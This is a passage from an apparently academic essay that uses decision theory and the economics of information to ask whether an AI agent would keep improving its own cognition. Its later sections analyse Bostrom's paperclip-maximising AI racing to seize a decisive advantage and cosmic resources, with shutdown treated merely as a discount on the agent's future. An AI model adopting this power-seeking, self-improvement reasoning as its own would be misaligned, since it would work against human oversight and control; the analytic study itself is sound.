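Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, make this allowance by changing what the agent chooses. Instead of choosing an act, it chooses a program, and the program chooses the act. Every program has a complexity on a given input, which could be its running time, the memory it uses, its length or how hard it is to think of. The agent's utility depends on this as well as on the result:

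$$EU(M) = \sum_s P(s)\,u\big(s,\,M(s),\,C(M,s)\big)$$

Here *M* is the program, *M(s)* is the act it chooses in state *s*, and *C(M,s)* is its complexity in that state. The states cover what the agent doesn't know about its own programs, such as how long one will run and whether its answer will be right. Some of these states are logically impossible. If the agent can't tell whether a number is prime, it has to treat both answers as possible, even though one contradicts arithmetic.

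With this change, running a calculation counts as making an observation. The value of computation, meaning the expected gain from a further step of reasoning, ignoring the time and other resources it uses, becomes a special case of the value of information. Good's reasoning then applies to thinking too. Under the same kinds of assumption, thinking that uses no such resources never lowers expected utility, though an agent's thinking may use them.

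The main example is a bet on whether a number is prime. In the version in Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, the agent gets a random odd number and wins $2 for a right answer, pays $1,000 for a wrong one, or collects $1 for passing. Traditional theory leaves out the cost of calculation, so it tells the agent to work out the answer however long the number is. But a right answer earns only $1 more than passing, so an agent should never spend more than $1 on the calculation. Halpern and Pass expect most people to pass on long numbers. (Fast tests for primes do exist, but we can suppose that the agent has no computer.)

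Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and beyond about 2,900 binary digits fewer than one odd number in a thousand is prime. For numbers that long, an agent that knows this can do slightly better than passing by answering "not prime" without calculating anything.

A rational agent can also ignore available evidence. Suppose it has to guess a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It scores 1 if it is right and loses 0.03 for each piece of evidence it reads. Each piece independently points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. An agent that reads one piece will be right 80 per cent of the time, and one that reads three and goes with the majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. Reading five would raise this to 94.2 per cent, but that would add less than 0.05 to its expected score, and it would lose 0.06 for reading the two extra pieces. An agent that has to decide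 in advance how many pieces to read should therefore read three and ignore the rest.

Halpern and Pass use examples like this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. They also explain how two people given the same evidence in the same order can reach opposite conclusions, even if both respond correctly to everything they read. If early evidence favours a defendant's innocence, a juror who already leaned that way may become confident enough to stop reading, while another reads on and finds stronger evidence of guilt.

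The same reasoning can explain why people stick with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, newly hired professors chose them much more often than older professors who already had a plan did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that comparing it with the others isn't worth the trouble.

Sometimes an agent can receive information without effort, but using it takes too much computation to be worthwhile. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent wins 100 if it correctly guesses a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth 1 on average. An informant sends the agent the product of two large primes and promises to reveal the number if the agent can find the primes. If factoring the product took no effort, the offer would be worth 99. If the effort outweighs that gain, the offer is worth nothing.

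### When cost is a reason to improve

The cost of thought can be a reason to get better at thinking as well as to think less. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. The agent has time to try only 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) of the 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) possible combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so its expected gain is about 95 cents.

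Suppose someone offers to tell the agent the first 20 digits of the combination. That would leave only 2<sup>20</sup> combinations to try, so the agent would be certain to open the safe and should be willing to pay almost $1,000,000 for the digits. By the usual calculation, though, they are worth nothing, because they don't tell the agent anything about what the secret is. A computer a million times as fast would also be worth close to $1,000,000, as would a method that found the combination in a million tries. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) compares buying such help to companies paying to learn how to speed up production and people buying books on speed-reading.

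If trying combinations took no time or resources, the agent would have no use for any of these things. It wants a faster computer only because thinking is slow. This helps the case for (b), that agents will on balance pursue better cognition, because it means we can't just subtract the time and resources that thinking takes from the benefits of self-improvement. Saving them may be much of the reason the agent would improve itself.

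The value of an improvement depends on what the agent can already do. Halpern and Pass show this with another version of the bet on primes, in which a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. If someone picks the number at random from those below 2<sup>40</sup>, the agent can always answer "not prime" and be right about 96 per cent of the time, so a good algorithm for recognizing primes is worth little to it. If primes and other numbers are equally likely, the agent will mostly have to pass, and the same algorithm is worth close to 9.

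### When to stop thinking

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about and for how long. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Good with proposing in 1968 that a chess program should choose what to analyse by how much the analysis would improve its move. He later used the name "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the problem of what to think about, and for how long, before they act. The computer scientists Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. The basic rule is to keep thinking only while the value of the next computation exceeds its cost. Economists who study rational inattention apply a similar rule to what people notice.

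An agent that follows this rule may be right to use a worse method. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 paper later put online, Horvitz (2013) points out that a rough approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis if delay is harmful enough. For example, the best diagnosis is of little use if the patient gets worse while the computer is working it out.

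Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculate the stopping point for a program whose answer keeps improving, but ever more slowly. After *t* seconds, the answer has a value of 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, which rises towards 1 at a speed that depends on *k*. Each second of delay costs *c*. The program should stop when another moment of thought would add exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

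$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k}{c}$$

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds, and the answer is worth 0.23 after subtracting the penalty for delay. If that penalty doubles, the program should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to only 0.02. If *c* is as large as *k*, the program shouldn't think at all. With higher stakes, it should think for longer.

The value of perfect information also limits how long an agent should expect to think. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations is at most that value divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the sealed box is worth 20, so if each report costs 1, the agent should ask for at most 20 reports on average.

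On a particular occasion, though, an agent can rationally spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues imagine a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. The agent can run simulations of the second option. Whenever it has seen as many successes as failures, it knows no more about that option than it did at the start. So if a simulation was worth running at the start, another is worth running now, whatever the agent has already spent. The agent can return to this position any number of times, though longer runs of simulations are less likely.

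In other cases, the number of computations has a strict limit. Suppose that the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that success is worth 1, and that each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01. Under Hay and colleagues' formula, the agent should never run more than 22 simulations.

### Stopping too early

An agent that asks only whether the next computation is worth its cost can stop too soon. Suppose the agent with the sealed box can go back to the 80 per cent informant, who charges 1 for each report and whose errors are independent. The first report was "empty", so the agent now gives the box a 20 per cent chance of being full. If the next report is "full", the two reports will cancel out and the box will again be worth 50, which is less than 60. One more report therefore can't change the decision, so the agent stops.

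But two more reports could change it. There is a 16 per cent chance that both are "full", in which case the box will be worth 80 and the agent will gain 20 by taking it. The two reports are therefore worth 3.2 on average. The agent should keep asking, because it needs the second report only if the first is "full" and so should expect to pay just 1.32.

The same mistake can stop an agent from improving itself. Suppose the agent trying to open the safe can double its computer's speed any number of times, for $1,000 each time. The first doubling adds only 95 cents to its expected earnings, and even the eleventh adds slightly less than $1,000. If the agent considers the doublings one at a time, it will never buy the first. Yet 20 doublings would cost $20,000 and make it certain of getting $1,000,000. Each doubling is worth more than the last until the agent is certain to open the safe, after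 which more doublings are worth nothing for this task.

Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early, but not too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent using this rule would do another computation, the best possible policy would too. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, note that the rule is exactly right when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. It fails in their example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, because one simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, even when two or more would be. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses the one-step assumption anyway, because it makes the value of thinking much easier to estimate, and acknowledges that it overlooks later opportunities to improve the plan.

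A far-sighted agent may keep improving itself even when the next improvement isn't worth the resources it takes, because it expects a series of improvements to be worthwhile overall. These examples therefore count against the quick objection to endless self-improvement that an agent will stop as soon as the next improvement isn't worthwhile by itself. But the agent still needs a reason to expect the series to be worthwhile, and in each example the possible gain is limited.

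### Deciding how long to decide

An agent that looks further ahead has to do more thinking. In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or accept a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent could try to find out whether the number is prime, but it may not know how long that would take or whether its calculator can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms, but then it would have to decide whether the book was worth buying. Each decision about how to decide raises another, so the agent seems to face an infinite regress.

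The economist John Conlisk drew attention to this problem in 1996. According to *Cognitive Economics*, working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than making the decision. If so, an agent that insisted on calculating exactly the right time would often put more effort into the calculation than it could save.

Lipman answers that the regress is a problem for the person modelling the agent, not for the agent. The modeller starts with the available actions, adds every way of thinking about which to choose, then every way of choosing among those, and so on. Lipman proves that this process, if continued far enough, produces a set of options that already includes every way the agent could refine its view of them, so there is nothing left to add. The agent doesn't have to work through all these levels and just chooses the option that looks best to it.

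This removes the apparent contradiction in saying that a limited agent chooses the best way to decide. But what looks best to the agent may not be best, and Lipman allows its perceptions to be totally inaccurate. So his result doesn't show how long an agent should think, or whether it will stop anywhere near the right time.

A more practical answer is to use a fixed rule that takes little computation. Horvitz and Breese include the time spent calculating when to stop in their model. In their example, the program takes 0.01 seconds to calculate the stopping time with a formula and then thinks for 9.16 seconds, so even a perfect method of deciding whether to use the formula could save almost nothing. This works because the program already has information about how quickly its answers improve and how harmful delay is. Halpern and Pass similarly don't count the effort of finding out which program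 is best, which they say suits agents with enough experience to know how the programs behave.

*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) examines what makes it rational to stop at some finite level of this regress, as people do every day. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) discusses two kinds of answer: weakening the standard so that a rational agent doesn't have to choose the best option at every level, or judging a choice by whether the process that produced it was rational. On the second view, an agent that follows a good rule for when to stop can be rational even if thinking longer would have been better in a particular case.

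An agent can also learn such a rule from experience. Callaway and colleagues built a program that estimates the value of thinking further by learning how to weight two quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of one more computation, which is a low estimate, and the value of perfect information, which is a high one. They tested it on a task where it could make up to 29 computations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. It won 1 if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. It came within about 5 per cent of the best possible policy at every penalty per computation they tried. Where the best policy made more than one computation, the program did between 7 and 36 per cent better than looking one step ahead. When the penalty was high, the best estimate gave no weight to perfect information, because an agent that can justify only one more step has no need to look further.

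But learning the rule took a lot of computation. The researchers tested 500 settings of the weights on 2,500 practice decisions each, or 1.25 million in all. That may be well worth it for an agent that will face this kind of decision millions of times, but one that will face it only ten times would do better with a crude rule.

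## Whether high stakes outweigh the cost of accuracy

The agent with the sealed box could never justify buying more than 20 reports on average, because perfect information about the box was worth only 20. Someone who expects advanced AI systems to keep improving themselves can accept this and reply that such systems will have far more to gain. This reply is most convincing in Bostrom's special case, where the agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence and its final goals are "fairly unbounded", so it can always use more of what it wants. Being first might give it a decisive advantage. It could then shape the future of life from Earth and use all the resources that life can reach according to its own preferences.

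Suppose the agent wants paperclips and could eventually reach a billion galaxies. A mistake that wasted a billionth of them would lose it a galaxy of paperclips, so it seems the agent should spend almost any amount of resources to avoid mistakes. How much thinking it would do also depends on how quickly thinking reduces error and whether thinking takes more resources when the stakes are higher.

The stakes of a decision are the difference in value, to the agent, between deciding rightly and deciding wrongly. Suppose a right decision is worth *V* and a wrong one is worth nothing. After *c* units of thought, the agent still has a chance *e*(*c*) of being wrong. If each unit costs 1, measured in the same currency as *V*, the agent should choose *c* to maximise

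$$V\,(1-e(c)) - c$$

It should therefore keep thinking until another unit of thinking would reduce its expected loss from error by only 1. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) works out the best policy for this kind of trade-off in statistics, where a wrong action and each further observation both bring a loss.

### Thought at a fixed price

Suppose the agent begins with an even chance of being wrong, and each unit of thought removes the same proportion of the remaining error. Then *e* = ½exp(−*kc*), where *k* measures how fast the agent's method works, and the best amount of thought is

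$$c^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kV}{2}$$

With *k* = 1, each unit of thinking removes about 63 per cent of the remaining error. An agent with a thousand at stake should use 6.2 units, and one with a billion at stake should use 20. That is only about three times as much thinking for stakes a million times higher. The chance of error falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, so the agent does end up almost perfectly accurate, but at a cost of only a fifty-millionth of what is at stake.

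Thinking often reduces error more slowly than this. Suppose instead that *e* = *a*/*c*<sup>α</sup>. The best amount of thought then grows in proportion to *V*<sup>1/(1+α)</sup>. If α = 0.5, the agent has to think four times as much to halve its error, and a millionfold rise in the stakes justifies ten thousand times as much thought. If *a* is also 0.5, an agent with a thousand at stake should do about 40 units of thinking and accept an 8 per cent chance of error. With a billion at stake, it should do about 397,000 units, which reduces the chance of error to 0.08 per cent.

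This slower kind of progress suits the defender of endless improvement much better, because the agent thinks a great deal and would think much more if the stakes rose again. But the agent still stops at a definite point for any given *V*, and the share of the stakes it spends on thinking falls from 4 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

Some problems can be solved completely. In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the nine squares in only 362,880 orders, so a program can check them all and find a move that further thought couldn't improve on. Higher stakes give the program more reason to finish the search but no reason to continue afterwards, provided it can rely on its own working. In general, if *C* steps solve the problem completely, the agent should stop after *C* steps however high *V* is.

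High stakes can still determine whether the agent starts. Suppose it has unlimited time to open the safe with the 40-digit binary combination and the secret worth $1,000,000. It should keep trying until the safe opens if each try costs less than about $0.0000018, and otherwise it shouldn't try at all. A more valuable secret would justify a higher price per try, but the agent would still have nothing left to find once the safe was open.

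### When thinking costs more at higher stakes

So far, a unit of thought has cost the same whatever the agent was deciding. Suppose instead that each unit costs a fixed share *s* of the stakes. The agent then maximises

$$V\,(1-e(c)-sc)$$

and *V* makes no difference to the best choice of *c*. If each unit costs 1 per cent of the stakes and removes error at the faster rate above, with *k* = 1, the agent should buy 3.9 units and accept a 1 per cent chance of error. This is so whether it has a thousand or a billion at stake.

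An agent that turns a ton of metal into computers can't also turn that metal into paperclips. It gives up the same number of paperclips whether it uses the computers to plan one factory or a galaxy full of factories. The same is true of the energy the computers use.

The loss from delay, by contrast, grows with the stakes. While the agent decides how to use a galaxy, the whole galaxy goes unused, and if some of it moves out of reach in the meantime, the agent loses a share of everything at stake. The expected loss from ruin also grows with the stakes. If each unit of thought carries a 1 per cent chance that a rival takes everything, the expected loss is a million times as large for an agent with a billion at stake as for an agent with a thousand at stake.

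Bostrom's special case is a contest to be first, so we can't treat these costs as minor complications. He observes elsewhere in the article that an agent that starts late may find its competitors have already secured the resources of the cosmos. But an agent that improves its thinking may be more likely to win, and an hour of self-improvement that saves two hours later doesn't delay it. The size of the prize doesn't determine whether the agent should stop to improve, because a larger prize increases both what it gains by winning and what it loses by being late.

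Most thinking probably has both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with the stakes. Suppose each unit costs 1 plus a millionth of the stakes. With a thousand at stake, the extra cost is negligible, and the faster thinker still buys 6.2 units. With a billion at stake, it buys 13.1 units instead of 20, and even much higher stakes would hardly increase this. The slower thinker buys about 4,000 units instead of about 397,000. A tiny risk of losing everything therefore matters little when the stakes are low, but at very high stakes it can limit thinking more than the price of hardware does.

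Even if an agent with a truly unbounded goal has infinitely much at stake, an expected-value calculation gives it no reason to be more accurate, because a 90 per cent chance of an infinite prize has the same infinite value as a 99 per cent chance. The stakes have to be finite but very large to support more thinking.

### The law of large demand

If each step towards accuracy has a fixed cost, how much high stakes matter depends on how quickly error falls with further steps. Error falls quickly when an agent is choosing between a few distinct possibilities and can collect independent evidence. For a prize of 1, Halpern and Pass's agent read three pieces of evidence about a hidden bit, each 80 per cent reliable and costing 0.03. If it still has to choose the number in advance, it should read 29 pieces for a prize of a thousand, 59 for a million and 89 for a billion. Each thousandfold rise in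 the prize adds about 30 pieces, at a total cost of about 0.90.

The agent can do better still by deciding after each piece of evidence whether to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that continues until the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other by a set ratio. In this example, each piece of evidence changes the odds by a factor of four, so the agent should stop when one answer leads by a set number of pieces. A lead of five gives odds of 1,024 to 1 and takes 8.3 pieces on average, whereas an agent that fixed the number in advance would need 21 for about the same accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. A lead of ten gives odds of about a million to one and takes 16.7 pieces on average, so reading twice as much makes the agent about a thousand times less likely to be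 wrong.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent chooses from a finite number of actions, doesn't know which of a finite number of states it is in, and buys independent signals at a price *p* each. They build on work from 1952 by the statistician Herman Chernoff, who used the mathematics of rare events to find how quickly a test's errors disappear as the sample grows. Each kind of signal has an index ρ between 0 and 1, which is lower for better signals. The difference in value between *n* signals and perfect information shrinks roughly as ρ<sup>*n*</sup>, so when signals are cheap the agent buys about

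$$n \approx \frac{\ln p}{\ln \rho}$$

of them. A longer version of the formula is accurate to within one signal once the price is low enough. Demand is "large" in this sense when a signal costs very little compared with the stakes, as in tests of a new aircraft or the final phase of a drug trial.

An agent that improves its sources of evidence will want less evidence for the same decision. If each piece of evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.8, and a thousandfold fall in the price leads the agent to buy about 31 more pieces. If each piece is right 90 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.6, and the same fall adds only about 14. The theorem excludes signals with just two possible values, like these, but their errors shrink at the same exponential rate.

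Moscarini and Smith rule out demand that grows as a power of the stakes, like the slower thinker's, but only when the possibilities are finite in number and the agent can tell them apart with enough evidence. The two possibilities that are hardest to distinguish then determine how fast the error falls. Someone measuring a length has no hardest pair, because for any two lengths there are two others closer together. If she averages repeated measurements, she needs four times as many to halve her typical error.

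The signals also have to be independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a forger produced all the evidence without regard to the truth, even unlimited evidence leaves the agent with a 0.5 per cent chance of guessing the hidden bit wrongly. Higher stakes would give the agent a reason to investigate the forger, but not to read more of the same evidence.

### Paying for information by the bit

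Economists have a more flexible theory, called rational inattention, in which agents choose what to find out as well as how much. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people as observing the world through a channel of limited capacity. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay) lets the agent process as much information as it likes but reduces its payoff for each unit of uncertainty it removes. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An agent that thinks two possibilities equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and learning which is true removes it.

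Suppose a prize worth *V* is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, the agent may open only one, and information costs 1 per bit. The agent can buy less than a full bit if it accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. By Matějka and McKay's formula, its odds of opening the right box are 2<sup>*V*</sup> to 1. For a prize of 1, it buys 0.08 bits and is right 67 per cent of the time. For a prize of 4, it buys 0.68 bits and is right 94 per cent of the time, and for a prize of 10, the figures are 0.99 bits and 99.9 per cent.

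Even for a prize of a billion, the agent never buys more than one bit, because one bit is enough to tell it which of the two boxes holds the prize. It would pay nearly 500 million for that bit, but the bit costs only 1. The number of possibilities sets the limit, and higher stakes only bring the agent closer to it. With 1,024 boxes the limit would be ten bits, and with a million boxes about 20.

In this model, multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing the price of information by that number. Sims's original agent has a fixed capacity, so it can't process more information in total when the stakes rise, though it can shift attention away from something else.

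An agent may also decide to learn nothing. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes an employer who can hire an applicant or settle for a known alternative. A good applicant is worth half a unit more than the alternative, and a bad one half a unit less. An employer who is already about 90 per cent confident that the applicant is good will hire without looking further. If the stakes doubled and information cost the same, she would have to be nearly 99 per cent confident to do so.

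When the unknown quantity can take any value, there is no limit to how much an agent could learn about it. Maćkowiak and colleagues also consider a manager who must set a price without knowing exactly what the market will bear. Her loss is proportional to the square of her error. Once the stakes are high enough for her to gather any information, she gathers one more bit each time they quadruple. A millionfold rise in the stakes therefore adds about ten bits. If she could learn only by averaging repeated measurements, the same rise would justify about a thousand times as many measurements.

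The difference is that an agent that pays by the bit can always ask for the next digit it doesn't know, while an agent that repeats a measurement mostly confirms digits it already knows. Maćkowiak and colleagues think that pricing information by the bit is reasonable when people can ask whatever questions they choose. They repeat Sims's example of a case where it isn't reasonable. A prospector who wants to know whether there is oil underground has to drill a test well, and she pays for the whole well however little she wants to know.

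### Why a little information can be worth less than its price

In the formulas for *e*(*c*), the first unit of thought is the most useful, but this isn't always true of information. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that such information is either useless in any amount or has increasing returns over some range.

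The agent with the sealed box is in this position, since an informant was worth nothing to it unless he was right more than 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent can buy any level of reliability, starting from 50 per cent, for 0.2 per point. An informant who is right 65 per cent of the time costs 3 and is worth only 2.5, but a perfect informant costs 10 and is worth 20. The agent should buy either perfect information or none, depending on whether the price is below or above 0.4 per point.

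*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why this happens. When an agent has a limited number of options, each is usually best over a range of beliefs. Information that moves the agent's beliefs only slightly will leave the same option best, so it can't improve the decision.

Multiplying all the payoffs by a million doesn't change this. The agent should still take the safe option until it is more than 60 per cent confident that the box is full, so the first ten points of reliability are still worth nothing. But each point above 60 is now worth a million times more, which can justify doing enough research to get past 60. A small rise in the stakes can therefore turn an agent that does no research into one that does a lot. This supports the argument for improvement in Bostrom's special case, but it also means that agents with less at stake may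 have no reason to make small improvements.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a condition under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the agent's preferences are. The condition depends only on how the information arrives.

But an agent that can choose the form its information takes can avoid the problem. Whitmeyer measures an amount of information by how far the agent's beliefs can be expected to move, and proves that even the first small amount is worth something if the agent gets each amount in its most useful form. The agent with the sealed box, for example, gains nothing from an informant who is right 55 per cent of the time, but a 10 per cent chance of hearing from a perfect informant is worth 2. If information comes in its least useful form, the first small amount is almost always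 worthless.

An agent that starts out undecided doesn't have this problem either. If the safe payment were 50 instead of 60, an informant who was right 51 per cent of the time would already be worth 0.5.

### What a better method is worth

Bostrom is right that an agent in his special case would value cognitive enhancement very highly, if we mean its total benefit. An agent with a billion at stake and an even chance of being right expects to lose half a billion by guessing, so it would pay nearly that much for near-perfect accuracy if it had no cheaper way to get it. But when it can buy thought at 1 per unit, with *k* = 1, it stops after 20 units, because the twenty-first would be worth only about 0.65. An agent can therefore be willing to pay a great deal for near-perfect accuracy and still have no reason to improve without limit.

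Cognitive self-improvement can also mean finding a faster method, which raises *k*. At *k* = 1, the agent with a billion at stake gives up about 21 in total, 20 for thinking and 1 for the small chance that it is still wrong. Even a method that gave the right answer instantly would save it only about 21 on this decision.

A faster method is worth far more to an agent that thinks slowly. If its present method is a million times slower than that of the agent with *k* = 1, it gives up about 7.2 million. Doubling its speed would save about 3.3 million, a second doubling another 1.8 million, and a third about 1 million. If it had to give up 1.5 million for each doubling, it should stop after two, even though it would still be 250,000 times slower than the agent with *k* = 1.

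These figures are for a single decision. If the agent with *k* = 1 expected to face a million decisions like this one, a perfect method would save it 21 million instead of 21.

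## Whether a long horizon justifies continual self-improvement

An agent pays for a better method once and can then use it in every later decision, so self-improvement is a kind of investment. Suppose an improvement costs *K* and adds *g* to the value of each of the agent's next *T* decisions. The improvement is worth making if

$$gT > K$$

The agent with a billion at stake would save about 21 per decision by switching to a perfect method. If the switch cost 1,000, it would pay off after 48 decisions.

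Omohundro's argument about the chess robot relies on this rule. How much self-improvement the argument justifies depends on how *g* changes as the agent keeps improving. Suppose the first improvement adds 1 to every later decision and costs 500, and each further improvement costs the same but adds half as much as the one before. An agent with 400 decisions ahead of it should make no improvements. With a million decisions ahead, it should make 11. The eleventh adds only about 0.001 per decision, but that totals about 977, while the twelfth would add about 488, which is less than its cost. With a billion decisions ahead, the agent should make 21.

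A horizon a thousand times as long therefore justifies ten more improvements, but those ten hardly matter. The whole series could add at most 2 to each decision, and the first 11 improvements already provide 1.999 of that, or 99.95 per cent. If the agent had infinitely many decisions ahead and cared about them all equally, it would never stop improving itself, because every improvement would eventually gain it more than it gave up to make it. But all the improvements after the first 11 would together add at most 0.001 to each decision.

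Most agents don't care equally about all their future decisions, or can't be sure of being around to make them. Suppose each decision counts for only γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is slightly less than 1. An endless series of gains is then worth *g* + γ*g* + γ²*g* and so on, which adds up to a finite amount, and the rule becomes

$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma} > K$$

Economists call this discounting. With γ = 0.999999, an agent with an endless future should make 11 improvements, the same number as an agent with a million decisions. With γ = 0.999 it should make one, and with γ = 0.99 none. The discount may reflect impatience or danger. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each decision that someone will switch the agent off for good, it in effect has about a thousand decisions left, however long it might otherwise have lasted.

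Now suppose the gains don't shrink, so that every improvement adds 1 to the value of each later decision, at a one-time loss of 500. The hundredth improvement is then as worthwhile as the first, and the agent has no reason to stop. The agent keeps going because the gains are steady. A long horizon isn't needed, since 501 later decisions are enough to make each improvement worthwhile.

Even steady gains give the agent a reason to stop if improvements take time. Suppose each decision is worth 1 to begin with, and each improvement takes as long as making 500 decisions. An agent with time for a million decisions then has to choose the number of improvements *n* that maximises

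$$(1+n)(1{,}000{,}000 - 500n)$$

The agent does best if it makes about 1,000 improvements, which take half of its time, and spends the other half using what it has learned. With a longer horizon, it should make more improvements but still stop about halfway.

### Learning over a working life

Economists have treated education as an investment for decades. In the standard model, from Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, a person divides her time between earning and learning so as to maximise the present value of her lifetime earnings. An extra unit of skill earns her *a* a year. If the interest rate is *r*, skills deteriorate at a rate δ, and she has *m* years left to work, the unit is worth

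$$\frac{a}{r+\delta}\left(1-e^{-(r+\delta)m}\right)$$

If a unit of skill earns 1 a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and skills don't deteriorate, the unit is worth 17.9 to someone with 45 years left to work, 12.6 to someone with 20 years left, and 4.4 to someone with five. Ben-Porath also assumes that learning faster makes each unit more expensive to acquire. A worker therefore learns most when she is young, perhaps full-time at first. Later she combines learning with work and gradually learns less until, on the day she retires, she has no reason to learn more.

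If she could work forever, the unit would be worth 20, only 12 per cent more than with 45 years left. Once she had started work, she would learn at a constant pace instead of tapering off. If her skills never deteriorated, they would grow without limit, though by a smaller percentage each year. If they did deteriorate, she would eventually learn only enough to replace what she lost.

Deterioration reduces the value of learning in the same way as interest does. Omohundro's robot may never forget a method for finding chess moves, but the method can still become less useful if its opponents adapt to it. If a method loses 10 per cent of its usefulness every year, its total benefit will never exceed about ten times its first year's benefit, even for an immortal agent that doesn't discount the future.

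This model depends heavily on the assumption that faster learning costs more. Ben-Porath points out that if people could acquire unlimited skill at a fixed or falling cost, the amount they wanted would be "either zero or infinite", and they would want it at once.

He also considers people who can learn only by using their existing skills, so that study raises their skills by a fixed percentage a year, *b*. They should then study full-time until the number of years they have left falls to

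$$-\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1-\frac{r}{b}\right)$$

If studying raises skill by 10 per cent a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a person should start work 13.9 years before the end of her horizon. With 60 years ahead of her, she would study for 46 of them, and with 600 years, she would study for 586. If studying raised skill by less than the interest rate, she shouldn't study at all in either case. Ben-Porath notes that real careers don't look like this, because people go on learning after they start work.

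An immortal student in this position would raise the present value of her earnings with every extra year of study, so she would always do better by starting work a year later. But if she put off work every year, she would never earn anything. Compounding growth can therefore make each further improvement rational even though improving forever would be pointless.

The relevant horizon is how many times an agent will use an improvement, not necessarily how long the agent lives. In *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input* (2007), Hazan shows that a longer life encourages more schooling in Ben-Porath's model only if people also work more over their lifetimes. This condition did not hold for American men born between 1840 and 1970, so the model can't explain their additional schooling by their longer lives.

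In the discussion of whether human behaviour counts against Omohundro, the reader who brought up holidays in Tahiti replied to Armstrong and his co-authors that people face constraints almost no AI would. People take a long time to learn, and the reader had read that lifetime income is highest for those who stop at a master's degree, because a doctorate takes too long. People also have short lives, decline mentally from about 40 or 50, and discount the future by at least 5 per cent a year, often by much more.

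These are all good reasons to invest less in learning, though they don't matter equally. We saw that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, an endless career makes a unit of skill only 12 per cent more valuable than a 45-year career does. At 1 per cent, it makes the unit almost three times as valuable. So an AI would need to be patient as well as long-lived to have much more reason to learn than a person does.

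The reader's reply explains why people might neglect self-improvement even if Omohundro is right about AI. But his prediction then depends on how long an AI will last, how much it discounts the future and how quickly it learns, none of which follows from its intelligence. A program that its maker will replace in six months has a shorter career than a schoolteacher, but if it makes a million decisions a day, it may have far more chances to use what it learns.

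### When to stop improving and start acting

An agent that improves itself first usually acts later. Suppose it can improve for *t* years before it acts, that what it achieves is proportional to its capability *Q*, and that each year of waiting loses it a fraction *c* of what it could have achieved. It should stop improving when

$$\frac{Q'(t)}{Q(t)} = c$$

The left side is the proportional growth of the agent's capability, and the right side is the proportional loss from waiting. If capability is growing by 12 per cent a year and the loss from waiting is 10 per cent, the agent should keep improving. It should act when growth falls to 10 per cent.

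Suppose the agent's capability is proportional to the time it has spent improving. Its growth rate is then 20 per cent a year after five years, 10 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after a hundred. If waiting reduces the value of acting by 10 per cent a year, the agent should act after ten years. If the reduction is 1 per cent a year, it should act after a hundred. As before, higher stakes don't change when the agent should act if the loss from delay grows in proportion to them.

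*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a case in which delay loses a huge amount in total but only a tiny proportion of what is possible. Bostrom estimates that each second we delay colonising our local supercluster loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential human lives, which could have been simulated on computers powered by its stars. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Reducing the risk of never colonising them by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which implies that a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of the total.

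Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care more about making technology safe than about developing it quickly, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that wants to turn the supercluster into paperclips. If each year of waiting reduces the number of paperclips it can make by a billionth, and its capability is proportional to the time it spends improving, the AI should improve itself for a billion years. This case supports continual self-improvement far more strongly than a human career does.

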